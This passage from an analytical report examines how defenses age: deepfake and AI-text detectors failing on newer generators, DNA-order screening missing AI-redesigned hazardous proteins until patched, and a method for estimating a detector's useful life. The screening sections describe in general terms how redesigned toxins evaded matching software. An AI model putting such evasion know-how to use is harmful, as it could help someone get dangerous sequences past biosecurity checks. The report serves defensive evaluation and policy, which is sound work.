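forward-transfer AUROC = (1/n) × [AUROC(C, D₁) + … + AUROC(C, Dₙ)].

Forward-transfer AUROC is a detector's average AUROC on the datasets it has not yet seen, so after the second dataset it is the average over the remaining four. Across all the main combinations of model and method, its mean was between 0.47 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. The detector that did best on datasets it had already seen averaged 0.92 on those, but only 0.53 on later ones.

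Fontana and colleagues propose that each generator leaves its own signature, which does not carry over to other generators, so no detector can keep working without updates. They also estimated how quickly a detector's remaining ability decays. The best score on the next dataset in any simulation was 0.594, or 0.094 above chance. On average, detectors kept 54% of their margin above chance from the next dataset to the one after it. If the margin keeps shrinking at that rate, the AUROC after k further datasets is

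0.5 + 0.094 × 0.54ᵏ,

which gives 0.55, 0.53 and 0.515 for the first three. However, the starting point of 0.594 was already so low that the detector had little left to lose. The main finding is the failure on the very next dataset.

The evidence for the signature hypothesis is limited. Six datasets provide only five moves from one dataset to the next, and larger models might generalize better. The datasets also differ in subject matter as well as generator. The first four consist mainly of faces, while the last two, COCOFake and CIFAKE, contain pictures of all kinds.

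COCOFake and CIFAKE both include images made with Stable Diffusion 1.4. If generator signatures were the whole explanation, detectors trained on COCOFake should have recognized many of CIFAKE's fakes, yet no detector scored above 0.594 on the next dataset. Something besides the generator must have confused them. It may have been image size, since *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists CIFAKE's images as only 32 pixels square.

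Xu and colleagues offer better evidence that signatures exist, because their fakes came from the same period and shared many source videos. But their results also suggest that signatures overlap. OmniAID averaged 79% on the other 15 sets after training on one of the two sets made with the video model LTX, but 51% after training on fakes from another model, AnchorCrafter. How well a detector works on a new generator therefore depends partly on which earlier generators it was trained on.

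### How far detection falls over time

The images that Chrysidis and colleagues collected from X come closer to isolating the effect of age, because the platform, the task and the detectors stayed the same from 2023 to 2025. The researchers report that detection rates fell by roughly 16 to 36 percentage points over that period.

| Model | Detection rate, early 2023 | Detection rate, late 2025 | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
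|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE (dedicated detector) | 74.7% | 39.3% | 35 | 47% |
| BFree (dedicated detector) | 70.7% | 41.7% | 29 | 41% |
| Gemma 3 (general model) | 82.2% | 62.2% | 20 | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general model) | 61.1% | 45.7% | 15 | 25% |

The false positive rates were high and barely changed, averaging between 15% and 31% depending on the model. RINE wrongly flagged about 31% of genuine images over the three years. By late 2025 it detected only 39% of fakes, so its output was weak evidence of whether an image was real or fake.

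The test has some weaknesses. The researchers identified AI-made images by using keywords and a general model to sort notes that X users had attached to posts. In a manual check, 91% of the "AI-generated" labels were correct, so some of the apparent misses were probably genuine images. The sample also includes only fakes that somebody noticed, and detectors might do worse on the rest.

A detector's performance can decline within months. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), at the Alan Turing Institute, built a detector with an AUROC above 0.998 on the deepfakes of its time. When they tested models trained on the same data against fakes made with techniques from six months later, the detection rate dropped by more than 30%.

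In February 2026, Ren, Zhou and colleagues published a broader test of 23 versions of freely available detectors on images from 291 generators. They used each detector as released. Average accuracy was about 79% on generators from 2020 and 2021 but about 38% on those from 2024. On three recent commercial generators, Flux Dev, Firefly v4 and Midjourney v7, it was between 18% and 30%.

The detectors behind these averages differed widely. The best averaged 75% accuracy overall and the worst 37.5%. A few remained nearly perfect on many recent generators, while others failed almost completely. The same detector's accuracy could also vary between collections of images, from 3% to almost 100% in the case of SAFE.

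Some of the low scores came from badly placed thresholds. With every detector, the researchers flagged images that scored above 0.5. In several cases a detector had an AUROC above 0.8 but an accuracy below 50%, so its scores were useful but the threshold was wrong. An organization with recent labeled examples could fix this by moving the threshold, without retraining the detector, but no threshold will help where the AUROC is near 0.5.

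### Fakes that people encountered online

Chandra and colleagues warned in March 2025 that academic tests overstated how well detectors work. They gathered media that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly fake, either on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service used mainly by journalists. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages.

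Nine open-source detectors, three each for video, audio and images, had performed very well on their original test data. On the new collection, the average AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.55 for video, from nearly 1 to 0.51 for audio, and from 0.97 to 0.54 for images. Chandra and colleagues report these as relative falls of 50%, 48% and 45%, though their published scores give 41% for video. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so a good detector whose score falls by about half loses nearly all its ability to tell real media from fake.

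Age explains only part of this. People tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves, so the collection probably contains more hard cases than older collections do. It also includes kinds of manipulation that the detectors were not designed for, such as videos where only one of several faces is fake, or where the forger altered an object but not the faces.

Two of the video detectors failed on diffusion videos largely because they had not been trained on any. They were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos in the collection that appeared to come from diffusion models than on the rest. After the researchers trained them on part of the collection, which included other diffusion videos, the gap narrowed to 5.4%.

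### Fully generated video

The *DF26* benchmark tested nine detectors, including two leading video detectors that fell to near chance. AUROCs across the nine ranged from 0.44 to 0.70. The fakes are five-second clips of one person speaking, made by seven video models released between July 2025 and March 2026. Each clip has the same setting and subject as a genuine video, so detectors could not identify the fakes by differences in scene.

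The drop could reflect both the age of the detectors' training data and a change in the kind of fake. All nine detectors had trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of videos with altered faces, whereas in *DF26* the generators made the entire scene. The same detectors scored between 0.76 and 0.94 on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 benchmark of swapped and animated faces, even though their training data was about six years old. The change in the kind of fake may therefore have lowered scores more than age did. But Celeb-DF++ includes fakes made with older methods, so it may understate the effect of age.

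Results also varied widely between generators. A detector called Effort had an AUROC of 0.14 on clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, so it usually rated genuine videos as more likely to be fake than the generated ones. Reversing its scores would not solve the problem, because on some other generators it was right more often than wrong. The two detectors that analyze movement between frames both scored more than 0.2 lower on commercial generators than on open-source ones. A vendor that tests its product only on open-source generators could therefore overstate its performance to buyers.

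People struggled with these clips as well. In 232 sessions, student volunteers watched short silent videos and judged whether each was real or fake. They identified 52.6% of the DF26 fakes, compared with 74.5% of those from Celeb-DF++. They also called 24% of the genuine clips fake, so their average accuracy across DF26 fakes and genuine clips was about 64%, somewhat better than chance.

Viewers could not tell real videos from those that one generator, LTX 2.3, made by animating the first frame of a real video. They called these clips fake 25.2% of the time, about as often as genuine ones. But three of the detectors had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.84 on the same clips. Software can still find traces that people cannot see, and an agency should not expect staff who review videos by eye to catch everything its detector misses.

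### Commercial products and general models

Commercial detectors have done better than free ones, though on video the advantage is small. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 commercial models from seven providers, using the versions available in December 2024.

The best video product had an accuracy of 78% and an AUROC of 0.79. It caught 77% of the fakes, and 77% of the videos it flagged were fake. Given the mix of real and fake videos in the collection, it must have wrongly flagged about a fifth of the real ones. The second and third best products had accuracies of 66% and 59%. At these error rates, the benefits agency would flag far more honest claimants than fraudsters.

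The image products produced fewer false positives. The two most accurate caught 79% and 71% of the fakes, and at least 97% of the images they flagged were fake. The best audio product was 89% accurate, but this figure is probably too high, because when the researchers could not trace a recording's source, they labeled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed and there was some other audible sign.

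None of the commercial products reached 90%, the researchers' lower estimate for trained human analysts. The researchers based that estimate on how often the people labeling the collection agreed with one another. Unlike the detectors, those people could search for an item's original source.

In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes that had circulated online since 2018. All the detectors had trouble, and simple alterations could fool them, especially in video. Paid tools outperformed free ones, and detectors from universities and governments did relatively poorly.

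General-purpose models rival dedicated detectors on still images and prose, but they have not yet been shown to do so on video. Xu and colleagues tested six general models with downloadable weights on their fake and genuine videos. Without examples to learn from, the models' accuracy ranged from 52% to 61%. The strongest closed models might do better, but a general model's ability to replace a text detector doesn't mean it can also replace a video detector.

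### What retraining recovers

Training a detector on recent fakes restores much of the lost performance. Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned the open-source detectors on 60% of their collection and tested them on the rest. The best video detector's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.82, and the best audio detector's from 0.58 to 0.92. Both came close to the leading commercial products, which suggests that the vendors' advantage lies mainly in their training data. Image detectors improved little, perhaps because they had only about 1,200 images to learn from.

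Fine-tuning worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of manipulation. Even after fine-tuning, the video detectors were 35% less accurate on videos manipulated somewhere other than the face. Most of them are designed on the assumption that any manipulation will be in the face, and training on more examples may not overcome that. An organization may therefore need a new type of detector for a new kind of fake, even though fresh samples may be enough to handle a new generator.

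Retraining a detector on a small amount of new material can improve its performance on several generators at once. For *DF26*, researchers retrained the best of the nine detectors on clips from a single open-source model, HunyuanVideo 1.5, in a category with only 71 genuine videos, then tested it on two other categories. The AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on Grok Imagine and from 0.77 to 0.96 on Google's Veo 3.1, though the detector had never trained on either. This is further evidence that some signatures carry over between generators.

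The detector did not get better at detecting clips from Kling 3.0, another commercial generator. The benefit also depended on the choice of training clips. Training instead on clips from Wan 2.2 left the average across all generators almost unchanged, and training on clips from LTX 2.3 lowered it from 0.76 to 0.72. Because new data can make a detector worse, a vendor has to test an update against many generators before releasing it.

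Fontana and colleagues report that their monthly detector updates used about 155 times less processor time than full retraining. For one model, the most demanding update method took 18 minutes for all 80 simulated months, while a single full retraining took 52 hours. The updated detector ended with an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.87 for the fully retrained one. Without protection against forgetting, the same model ended at 0.59 after training on each month's sample.

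Much of the saving came from using less data. The updates used at most 64,000 samples, while full retraining used about 5.8 million. The comparison also excludes the work of finding new fakes and confirming that they are fake, which may cost more than the computing. Legal terms can also limit retraining. The platform that supplied DF26's commercial clips prohibits training models on them, so researchers can use them to show that a detector has failed but not to repair it.

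## The record of DNA-order screening against AI-designed proteins

DNA-order screening has aged differently from text and image detection. In late 2023, researchers found that AI-redesigned versions of hazardous proteins could get past the software that checks orders. Developers patched the software in about ten months, and the patched tools caught on average 97% of the redesigned proteins judged most likely to work. Checking orders before making the DNA remained useful, although the rule for what to flag had to be updated.

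### Why companies check DNA orders

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a gene is a stretch of DNA that determines which amino acids a cell joins together and in what order. A researcher studying a protein can send its gene's sequence to a company that makes DNA to order. Short pieces can arrive within 24 hours in many places and whole genes in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), a report from EBRC, a US engineering-biology consortium.

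The same service could supply someone who wants a toxin or part of a dangerous virus. To prevent this, an industry group called the International Gene Synthesis Consortium introduced screening in 2009, and the US health department published recommendations in 2010. Companies compare the ordered sequence with known hazards and verify the customer. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, verification includes judging whether the customer's institution is legitimate and whether the stated research purpose is plausible.

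AI design tools produce a sequence on a computer, but someone still has to make the DNA before a cell can build the protein. IFP's field guide *How to secure the DNA supply chain* calls synthetic DNA the highest-leverage chokepoint in the biological threat chain. Almost every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen relies on it, and the supply of complex genes is concentrated in a few companies and countries.

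### Why a matching rule can age

Screening software compares each order with databases of known pathogens, toxins and other sequences of concern, and flags the order if the resemblance passes a threshold. It compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. This works well when a hazardous sequence resembles one already in the database.

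A protein's function depends largely on its folded shape, and different chains of amino acids can fold into similar shapes. AI tools can propose chains that should keep a protein's shape but share much less of its sequence. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* likens this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. A screening rule that matches sequences can miss the redesigned protein, just as a plagiarism checker that looks for copied wording can miss a paraphrase.

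Unlike a detector of AI-written text, screening software does not try to tell whether an AI made the sequence. Researchers use AI to design proteins for medicine and industry, so a sequence's origin would not show whether it was dangerous. New design tools make matching less reliable by widening the range of sequences that might be dangerous. A company could lower the threshold for a match, but it would then flag more harmless proteins that resemble hazardous ones.

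Those false flags matter because malicious orders are rare. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, James Diggans of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience put the number of people who have tried to make malicious proteins at "close to zero". Suppose a company receives a million orders a year and one is malicious. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, its staff would have to review about 1,000 legitimate orders to find it.

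Because attacks are rare, obsolescence is also hard to notice. A bank eventually learns about some of the fraud it missed, but a DNA company may go years without receiving a malicious order. The company can only learn that its screening software has become less effective by testing it.

### The confidential test of four screening systems

In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, asked whether AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software would miss them. Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, generated thousands of versions of one toxin on a computer. Most of them might have evaded screening, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. The team called the work The Paraphrase Project, and its project page dates the first internal report to October 27, 2023.

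To fix the weakness, the two researchers then worked with two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and with three developers of screening software, RTX BBN Technologies, Battelle and Aclid. Researchers from the University of Birmingham and from IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, also took part.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues designed about 76,000 variants of 72 hazardous proteins and tested them on four screening systems (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*, 2025). The systems flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the variants. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reported that not every system could reliably detect the redesigned sequences.

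The developers then patched their software. The final versions caught an average of 97% of the variants whose computer scores suggested they were more likely to keep the original protein's function. This average excludes variants with worse scores, so it is not a detection rate for all 76,000. It also does not show whether any one system performed much worse than the rest, or how many harmless orders the patched software flagged.

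Many of the remaining 3% might not work, and an attacker who did not know which ones did would probably have to order several. Each order would give the software another chance to flag one, which could prompt the company to investigate the customer.

### Ten months to a patch

The team worked confidentially for about ten months to develop and distribute the patches, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. It followed the computer security practice of keeping a newly found flaw secret until a fix is in place. The study came out on October 2, 2025, just over 23 months after the internal report. If the ten months began soon after that report, the patches were ready by about autumn 2024, roughly a year before the public learned of the problem.

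Ten months is slow compared with the pace of AI releases. Pangram's makers took about two months to restore much of their text detector's performance on GPT-5.4. But the DNA team also had to design a test, decide whom it could safely tell, and get rival companies to work together, so a second round would probably go faster. Horvitz imagined screening software that receives regular patches in the background, as Windows does.

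The delay probably did little harm, because the researchers found the weakness before anyone was known to have exploited it. Makers of deepfake detectors rarely have that advantage, since fraudsters can start using a new generator the day it comes out. A defense that takes ten months to update may be good enough when researchers look for weaknesses in advance and attacks are rare, but it would be far too slow for the benefits agency.

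In heise online's *Study*, Jens Meiler of Vanderbilt University objected that the study made the problem look newer than it was, since researchers had already been working on it for two or three years. Gunnar Schröder of Forschungszentrum Jülich thought AI had significantly increased the risk because many more scientists could now use the technology.

### Whether the redesigned proteins would work

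The team did not make any of the proteins. It used computer predictions to judge which variants would probably keep their function. Some highly rated variants may not function, and some of those left out of the 97% figure may work.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University noted that going from a toxin's sequence to enough functional protein takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Krasnogor still considered the risk serious, because AI could make those steps easier too.

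Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues tested this in the laboratory in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, using harmless proteins as stand-ins for hazardous ones. Their results suggest that the AI tools they tested may not be able to produce proteins that both keep working and differ enough from the originals to evade patched screening software. This is reassuring, though hazardous proteins may not behave like the harmless stand-ins. Wittmann, Horvitz and Diggans worked on both studies, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

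*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) reported a harder test of the four patched systems, in which an order contained only short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two systems recognized these reliably without further changes. One of the others missed too many hazardous pieces and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

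The researchers concluded that patched software is effective against widely used design tools. However, they took their test sequences from the original project and kept only those that at least three of the four systems had flagged at full length. The study therefore tested the patches on short pieces of variants that most of the systems already recognized, not on designs from newer AI tools.

Nakajima and Mizuno tracked the detection rates of text detectors across 23 model versions. Nobody has published a comparable series for DNA screening, so there is no good estimate of how quickly the patched software will become less effective. Wittmann and colleagues expect this to happen as AI design improves, but they judged that the AI design tools available at the time were largely incapable of making working proteins different enough to require another approach to screening.

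*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* makes a similar but less precise forecast that screening may keep credible pandemic agents from becoming widely accessible for many years, while protein design gradually undermines it. A gradual decline would be easier to manage than the sudden failures of text detectors. But the 2023 weakness was already serious when researchers first looked for it, so regular testing matters whether screening declines gradually or suddenly.

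### Managed access to the test data

The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts, who disagreed about how much of the study to publish. Publishing all of it could have helped attackers find sequences that screening software misses, but other researchers needed some of it to check the results or improve the software.

The team chose to have IBBIS manage access to the data and code. Researchers who want access give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, and approved users sign agreements that include confidentiality terms. *Science* accepted the arrangement, which Microsoft believes was a first for a leading journal.

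The arrangement also lets IBBIS release material once the risk has passed, and lets another trusted organization take over if IBBIS closes. An endowment pays for the program. Approved researchers can therefore extend the original work, unlike anyone who wants to retrain a detector on DF26's commercial clips.

Secrecy makes it harder for buyers to compare products. Jabarian and Imas recommended regular public audits of text detectors, but an attacker could use a public ranking of DNA screening systems to choose a supplier. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set 2030 goals that address both concerns. They want 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, but want public information to stay vague enough that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.

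### An aging rule at a lasting checkpoint

The 2023 weakness was in the matching rule. AI had made it possible to disguise a hazardous sequence, but an attacker still needed the DNA, and companies could inspect each order before filling it. Because companies were already screening orders, developers could improve the software without creating a new process for receiving orders, reviewing flags or contacting customers.

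The customer check also works the same way whatever the sequence looks like, much as calling a suspicious caller back on a trusted number works however convincing the caller sounds. The check can fail if a legitimate customer has bad intentions or someone steals a customer's identity, but neither failure depends on AI protein design.

DNA-order screening can use several kinds of test. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that predicts what a protein does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. Wittmann and colleagues suggest that screening very short sequences may also require information about the customer and other orders. They report that developers have begun work on such tools but that none is ready for everyday use.

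Google DeepMind has developed SynthID Bio, a prototype watermark for AI-designed proteins. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as another way to make DNA suppliers more confident in what they ship. A watermark can only help with designs from tools that apply it, and someone using a different tool would still have to get past the other checks.

The US rules for the checkpoint have changed repeatedly since 2009:

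| Date | Rule | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Health department guidance | Recommended sequence and customer checks for makers of double-stranded DNA |
| 2023 | Revised guidance | Responded to wider use of benchtop synthesizers and easier conversion between types of genetic material |
| 2024 | Federal framework | Made buying from suppliers that screen a condition of federal life-sciences funding |
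| November 2026 | National policy | Requires government-verified screening software and adds penalties |

Some of these changes had little to do with AI. A notice in the Federal Register (2023) explained that laboratories could now easily convert between RNA and DNA, so guidance limited to double-stranded DNA no longer made sense. More laboratories also had benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA on site.

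The benchtop machines could make screening by suppliers less useful, because fewer sequences will pass through a supplier if laboratories make more of their own DNA. Screening also has no effect on people who alter existing DNA without ordering a new sequence, or who buy from a company that does not screen. IFP estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers need to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully, provided that outsiders can't tell which ones do.

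### Rules in the United States

The 2024 US framework set some details that soon needed updating. It asked for software that could recognize sequences of concern in pieces as short as 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA) and recommended lowering that minimum to 50 by October 2026. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an executive order in May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace the framework.

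The government issued the replacement on November 5, 2026, 18 months after the order and 15 months after its deadline. It took almost twice as long to replace its rules as the developers had taken to patch their software. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027.

Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and check every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified. New benchtop synthesizers must run only jobs that verified software has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding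 and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years.

The policy combines a fixed technique with a performance test. It sets the 50-nucleotide minimum and has NIST maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. NIST will also test software and suppliers by simulating attacks, rather than relying on suppliers' assurances. If NIST keeps adding new AI designs to those tests, suppliers will have to keep their software current to stay certified.

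The policy requires a review at least every four years, which is a long time in AI protein design. NIST's tests will matter more than that review, but the agency's duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but questioned whether NIST would get the money to do so much work in so little time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). That article is a Chinese news report that draws on coverage in *Science*.

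Endy's worry about funding applies to any renewable defense. If NIST could not afford new tests, software could stay certified because it had passed old ones. A supplier would then comply with the rules while its software became less able to catch new designs.

Other experts were more concerned about what the policy leaves out. Kevin Esvelt of MIT criticized the minimum length and the restriction to federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines.

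Gronvall also called for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. These measures would still be useful if screening failed, because they do not depend on recognizing a sequence, and they can also help against natural outbreaks. However, they limit the damage from an outbreak instead of preventing one.

Congress is considering two bipartisan screening bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. NTI, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger screening laws, wants a combined bill to cover every supplier and buyer. It also wants the Commerce Department to review the rules every two years and NIST to test software against AI-designed sequences. A law would be harder for a future administration to withdraw than the present policy, but Congress would need to leave technical details to the agencies, which could update them quickly.

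### Rules in the European Union and Britain

Neither the EU nor Britain has gone as far as the United States in publishing a test-based system. The EU's screening proposal is part of its planned Biotech Act. Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reports that ministers agreed in June 2026 on the directive, one part of the package. This agreement does not by itself oblige companies to screen. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024.

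*Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* criticizes the frameworks in Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the EU for relying too heavily on lists of known pathogens. Such lists give companies a clear common minimum standard, and screening against them still catches unmodified hazards. But if a law defined screening only as comparison with a list, a supplier could comply while missing redesigned proteins that better software would catch.

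US screening rules may influence foreign suppliers before their own countries pass laws. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that they may adopt screening to keep access to US customers. Hopkins recommends that US rules follow international standards and build on NIST's benchmarks, which measure what screening software can do. Suppliers in several countries could then use different methods and still have to pass the same tests.

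## Estimating how long a defense will stay useful

An organization can estimate a defense's useful life by testing it on generators in the order they came out and counting how often a new one defeats it. Multiplying this failure rate per release by the number of releases a year gives the obsolescence rate. For text detectors, the best available data suggest an average of about 1.6 years before a failure, but they include only two failures, so the true figure could be anywhere from six months to thirteen years.

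### Deciding what counts as failure

The organization should define failure before it sees any results, so that it cannot adjust the definition to excuse bad results. Suppose the benefits agency's detector costs $50,000 a month to run, including staff reviews, and each deepfake it catches saves $1,000. If 100 deepfakes arrive each month, the detector has to catch at least 50 to pay for itself, so a detection rate below 50% counts as failure.

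That floor covers new generators and adaptation by fraudsters, but not the other causes of obsolescence. If fraud moves to another route and only 40 deepfakes a month arrive, even a perfect detector would cost more than it saves. If a rival product catches as many for half the price, the old one is no longer worth its fee. The agency also has to track how many deepfakes it receives and what the best alternative costs.

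### Testing in order of release

Time-ordered testing comes largely from research on malware. Researchers used to mix samples from all years at random, train a classifier on some and test it on the rest. Malware comes in families of near-copies, so with random mixing the classifier trains on a relative of almost every program in the test. In real use, it also faces new families that appear after training ends.

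*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this practice had inflated results. It tested two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MAMADROID, on about 130,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. It used the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged apps that are malware, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. With random mixing, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MAMADROID 0.83. Trained on apps from 2014 and tested on later ones, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

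They proposed three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training item must be older than every test item.
- Harmful and harmless items in each test period must come from the same dates.
- The test must contain about the same proportion of harmful items as real use.

Breaking the second rule lets a classifier score well by detecting the period instead of the threat. MAMADROID's score rose from 0.32 to 0.65 when the malware and harmless apps came from different periods. Chrysidis and colleagues followed this rule in their study of images on X, matching genuine images to AI-made ones by year.

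The third rule matters because F1 depends on the mix of positive and negative examples in the test set. A version of MAMADROID trained mostly on malware had an F1 of 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malware and 0.30 when 10% were. Detection and false positive rates do not depend on the mix, so they are better measures to record. The agency can then apply them to its own numbers of genuine and fake videos.

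Similar tests now exist for AI-made images. *AI-GenBench* (2025) divides 36 generators into nine groups of four by release date, trains a detector on all the groups so far, and tests it on the next one. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) adopted this benchmark because tests on unfamiliar generators often ignore release order. A detector trained on a 2024 generator may do well on an unfamiliar one from 2022, but that result is not evidence that it will do well on one from 2026.

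Malware researchers have also extended the method. *LAMDA* (2025) provides more than a decade of Android malware for measuring decay. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an expanded version of the original study, found less change over time in Windows and PDF malware than in Android malware. A decay rate measured for one kind of threat may therefore be wrong for another, even a closely related one.

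Reliable labels can take time to obtain. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their data in 2016 partly because antivirus companies' verdicts on a new app take about a year to settle. The agency may similarly confirm a fraud only months after paying the claim. It can get faster results by testing the defense on deepfakes it makes with each new generator, and use confirmed frauds as a slower check.

### Fixing the threshold

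The agency should next decide how many honest claimants it can accept flagging each month. If staff can review about 100 of the 9,900 honest claimants, the false positive rate can be at most 1%. The agency uses genuine videos to set a threshold that meets this limit, then keeps the same threshold for every generator. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) follows this design. It takes detectors trained on older image generators and tests them on Stable Diffusion 3.5 without retraining them or changing the threshold.

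Skipping this step can make a useless detector look good. In *WaveDetect*'s tests, RADAR and Binoculars had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.84, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, RADAR caught only 0.9% of the machine-written texts, while Binoculars caught 36%.

Setting the threshold also requires many genuine videos of the right kind. With only 100, one unusual video would determine where a 1% threshold falls. Nakajima and Mizuno used at least 5,000 human-written abstracts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that an open version of Pangram flagged fewer human-written pages than Binoculars did on .gov and .edu sites, but more on .com sites. The agency therefore cannot rely on a false positive rate that a vendor measured on other people's videos.

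### Recording each new generator

For each new generator, the agency records the release date, the number of fakes tested, the detection rate, and whether the rate was above the floor. Small samples make that comparison unreliable. If a detector catches 12 of 20 fakes, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If it catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

Some detectors refer items they are unsure about to staff. As such a detector becomes outdated, its referrals may rise instead of its misses, so the agency should log referrals too. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) offers a way to test whether a classifier's confidence remains reliable as malware changes.

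The detector can remain useful for a while after a new generator defeats it. Suppose it catches 95% of fakes from older generators and 4% from the new one. If the new generator makes a fifth of the fakes, the detector still catches 77% overall. It falls below the agency's 50% floor only when the new generator makes about half of them. An estimate based on release dates therefore gives the earliest date the detector could fail, and the agency may have some months after that before fraudsters switch.

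### Converting failures into a yearly rate

Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment with detectors trained only on past versions has enough data for an example. It covers 20 model version changes, and detection collapsed at two of them, a failure rate of 10% per change. Any floor between 50% and 85% would give the same result, because the detection rate was far below 50% at the two failures and above 85% at the other 18 changes.

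The versions span about 38 months, which makes 6.3 changes a year. The calculation is then:

obsolescence rate = 6.3 × 0.10 = 0.63 failures a year

expected useful life = 1 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 1.6 years.

Many detectors would fail sooner than this average. The chance of getting through a year without a failure is 0.9^6.3, or about 51%, so roughly half would fail within a year. The few that lasted much longer would raise the average.

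Two failures in 20 changes could also easily be the result of good or bad luck. The exact 95% interval, which includes every failure rate that would not make this count very surprising, runs from 1.2% to 31.7% per change. Two or more failures would have a 2.5% chance of occurring if the true rate were 1.2%, and two or fewer would have the same chance if it were 31.7%.

| | Low failure rate | Best estimate | High failure rate |
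|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure per change | 1.2% | 10% | 31.7% |
| Failures a year | 0.08 | 0.63 | 2.0 |
| Expected useful life | About 13 years | About 1.6 years | About 6 months |

More data would narrow this range slowly. If the next ten changes brought no failures, the estimate would rise to 2.4 years, with a range from about 9 months to 19 years.

The estimate also depends on the false positive rate. At 5% instead of 1%, the detectors caught enough of GPT-5's rewrites to meet a 50% minimum detection rate. Only Muse-Glimmer would then count as a failure, and the expected life would double to about 3.2 years, but there would be five times as many false accusations.

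### What the example assumes

Pooling the three companies' results treats their releases as equally likely to defeat a detector. Detectors failed after one of 13 version changes at OpenAI, one of three at Meta and none of four at Alibaba. These counts are too small to show whether the companies differ. Alibaba's result, for example, is compatible with a failure rate as high as 60% per change.

The interval also treats the changes as independent, though some are closely related. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on the same date, and Nakajima and Mizuno tested all three against detectors trained on the same earlier versions. The interval is therefore probably too narrow.

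The estimate also assumes a constant rate, but the pace of releases in the data varies. The study's Meta and Alibaba versions begin only in the second half of 2024, so the early period contains few changes. From mid-September 2024 to August 2026, there were 17 changes, or about nine a year. At that pace, the expected life is 1.1 years, and including models from Google, Anthropic and others would add more releases.

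The chance of failure also differs between releases. Nakajima and Mizuno classify four changes as new generations or architectures: GPT-5, Muse-Glimmer, Llama 4 and Qwen3. Detection collapsed at two of those four and at none of the other 16. Organizations therefore have more reason to worry about a new model family than about a minor update, although four cases are too few to estimate a separate failure rate for new families.

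The 1.6-year figure estimates how long a regularly updated defense would work before a new release defeated its latest update, because the researchers retrained these detectors on every earlier version from the same company. Retraining can also repair a failure, since detectors trained on the new version's own text caught nearly all of it, but a defense that is never updated would not recover this way. If each repair took two months, about as long as Pangram's makers needed after GPT-5.4, a rate of 0.63 failures a year would mean a little over one month of poor detection a year.

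### Gradual decay and sudden collapse

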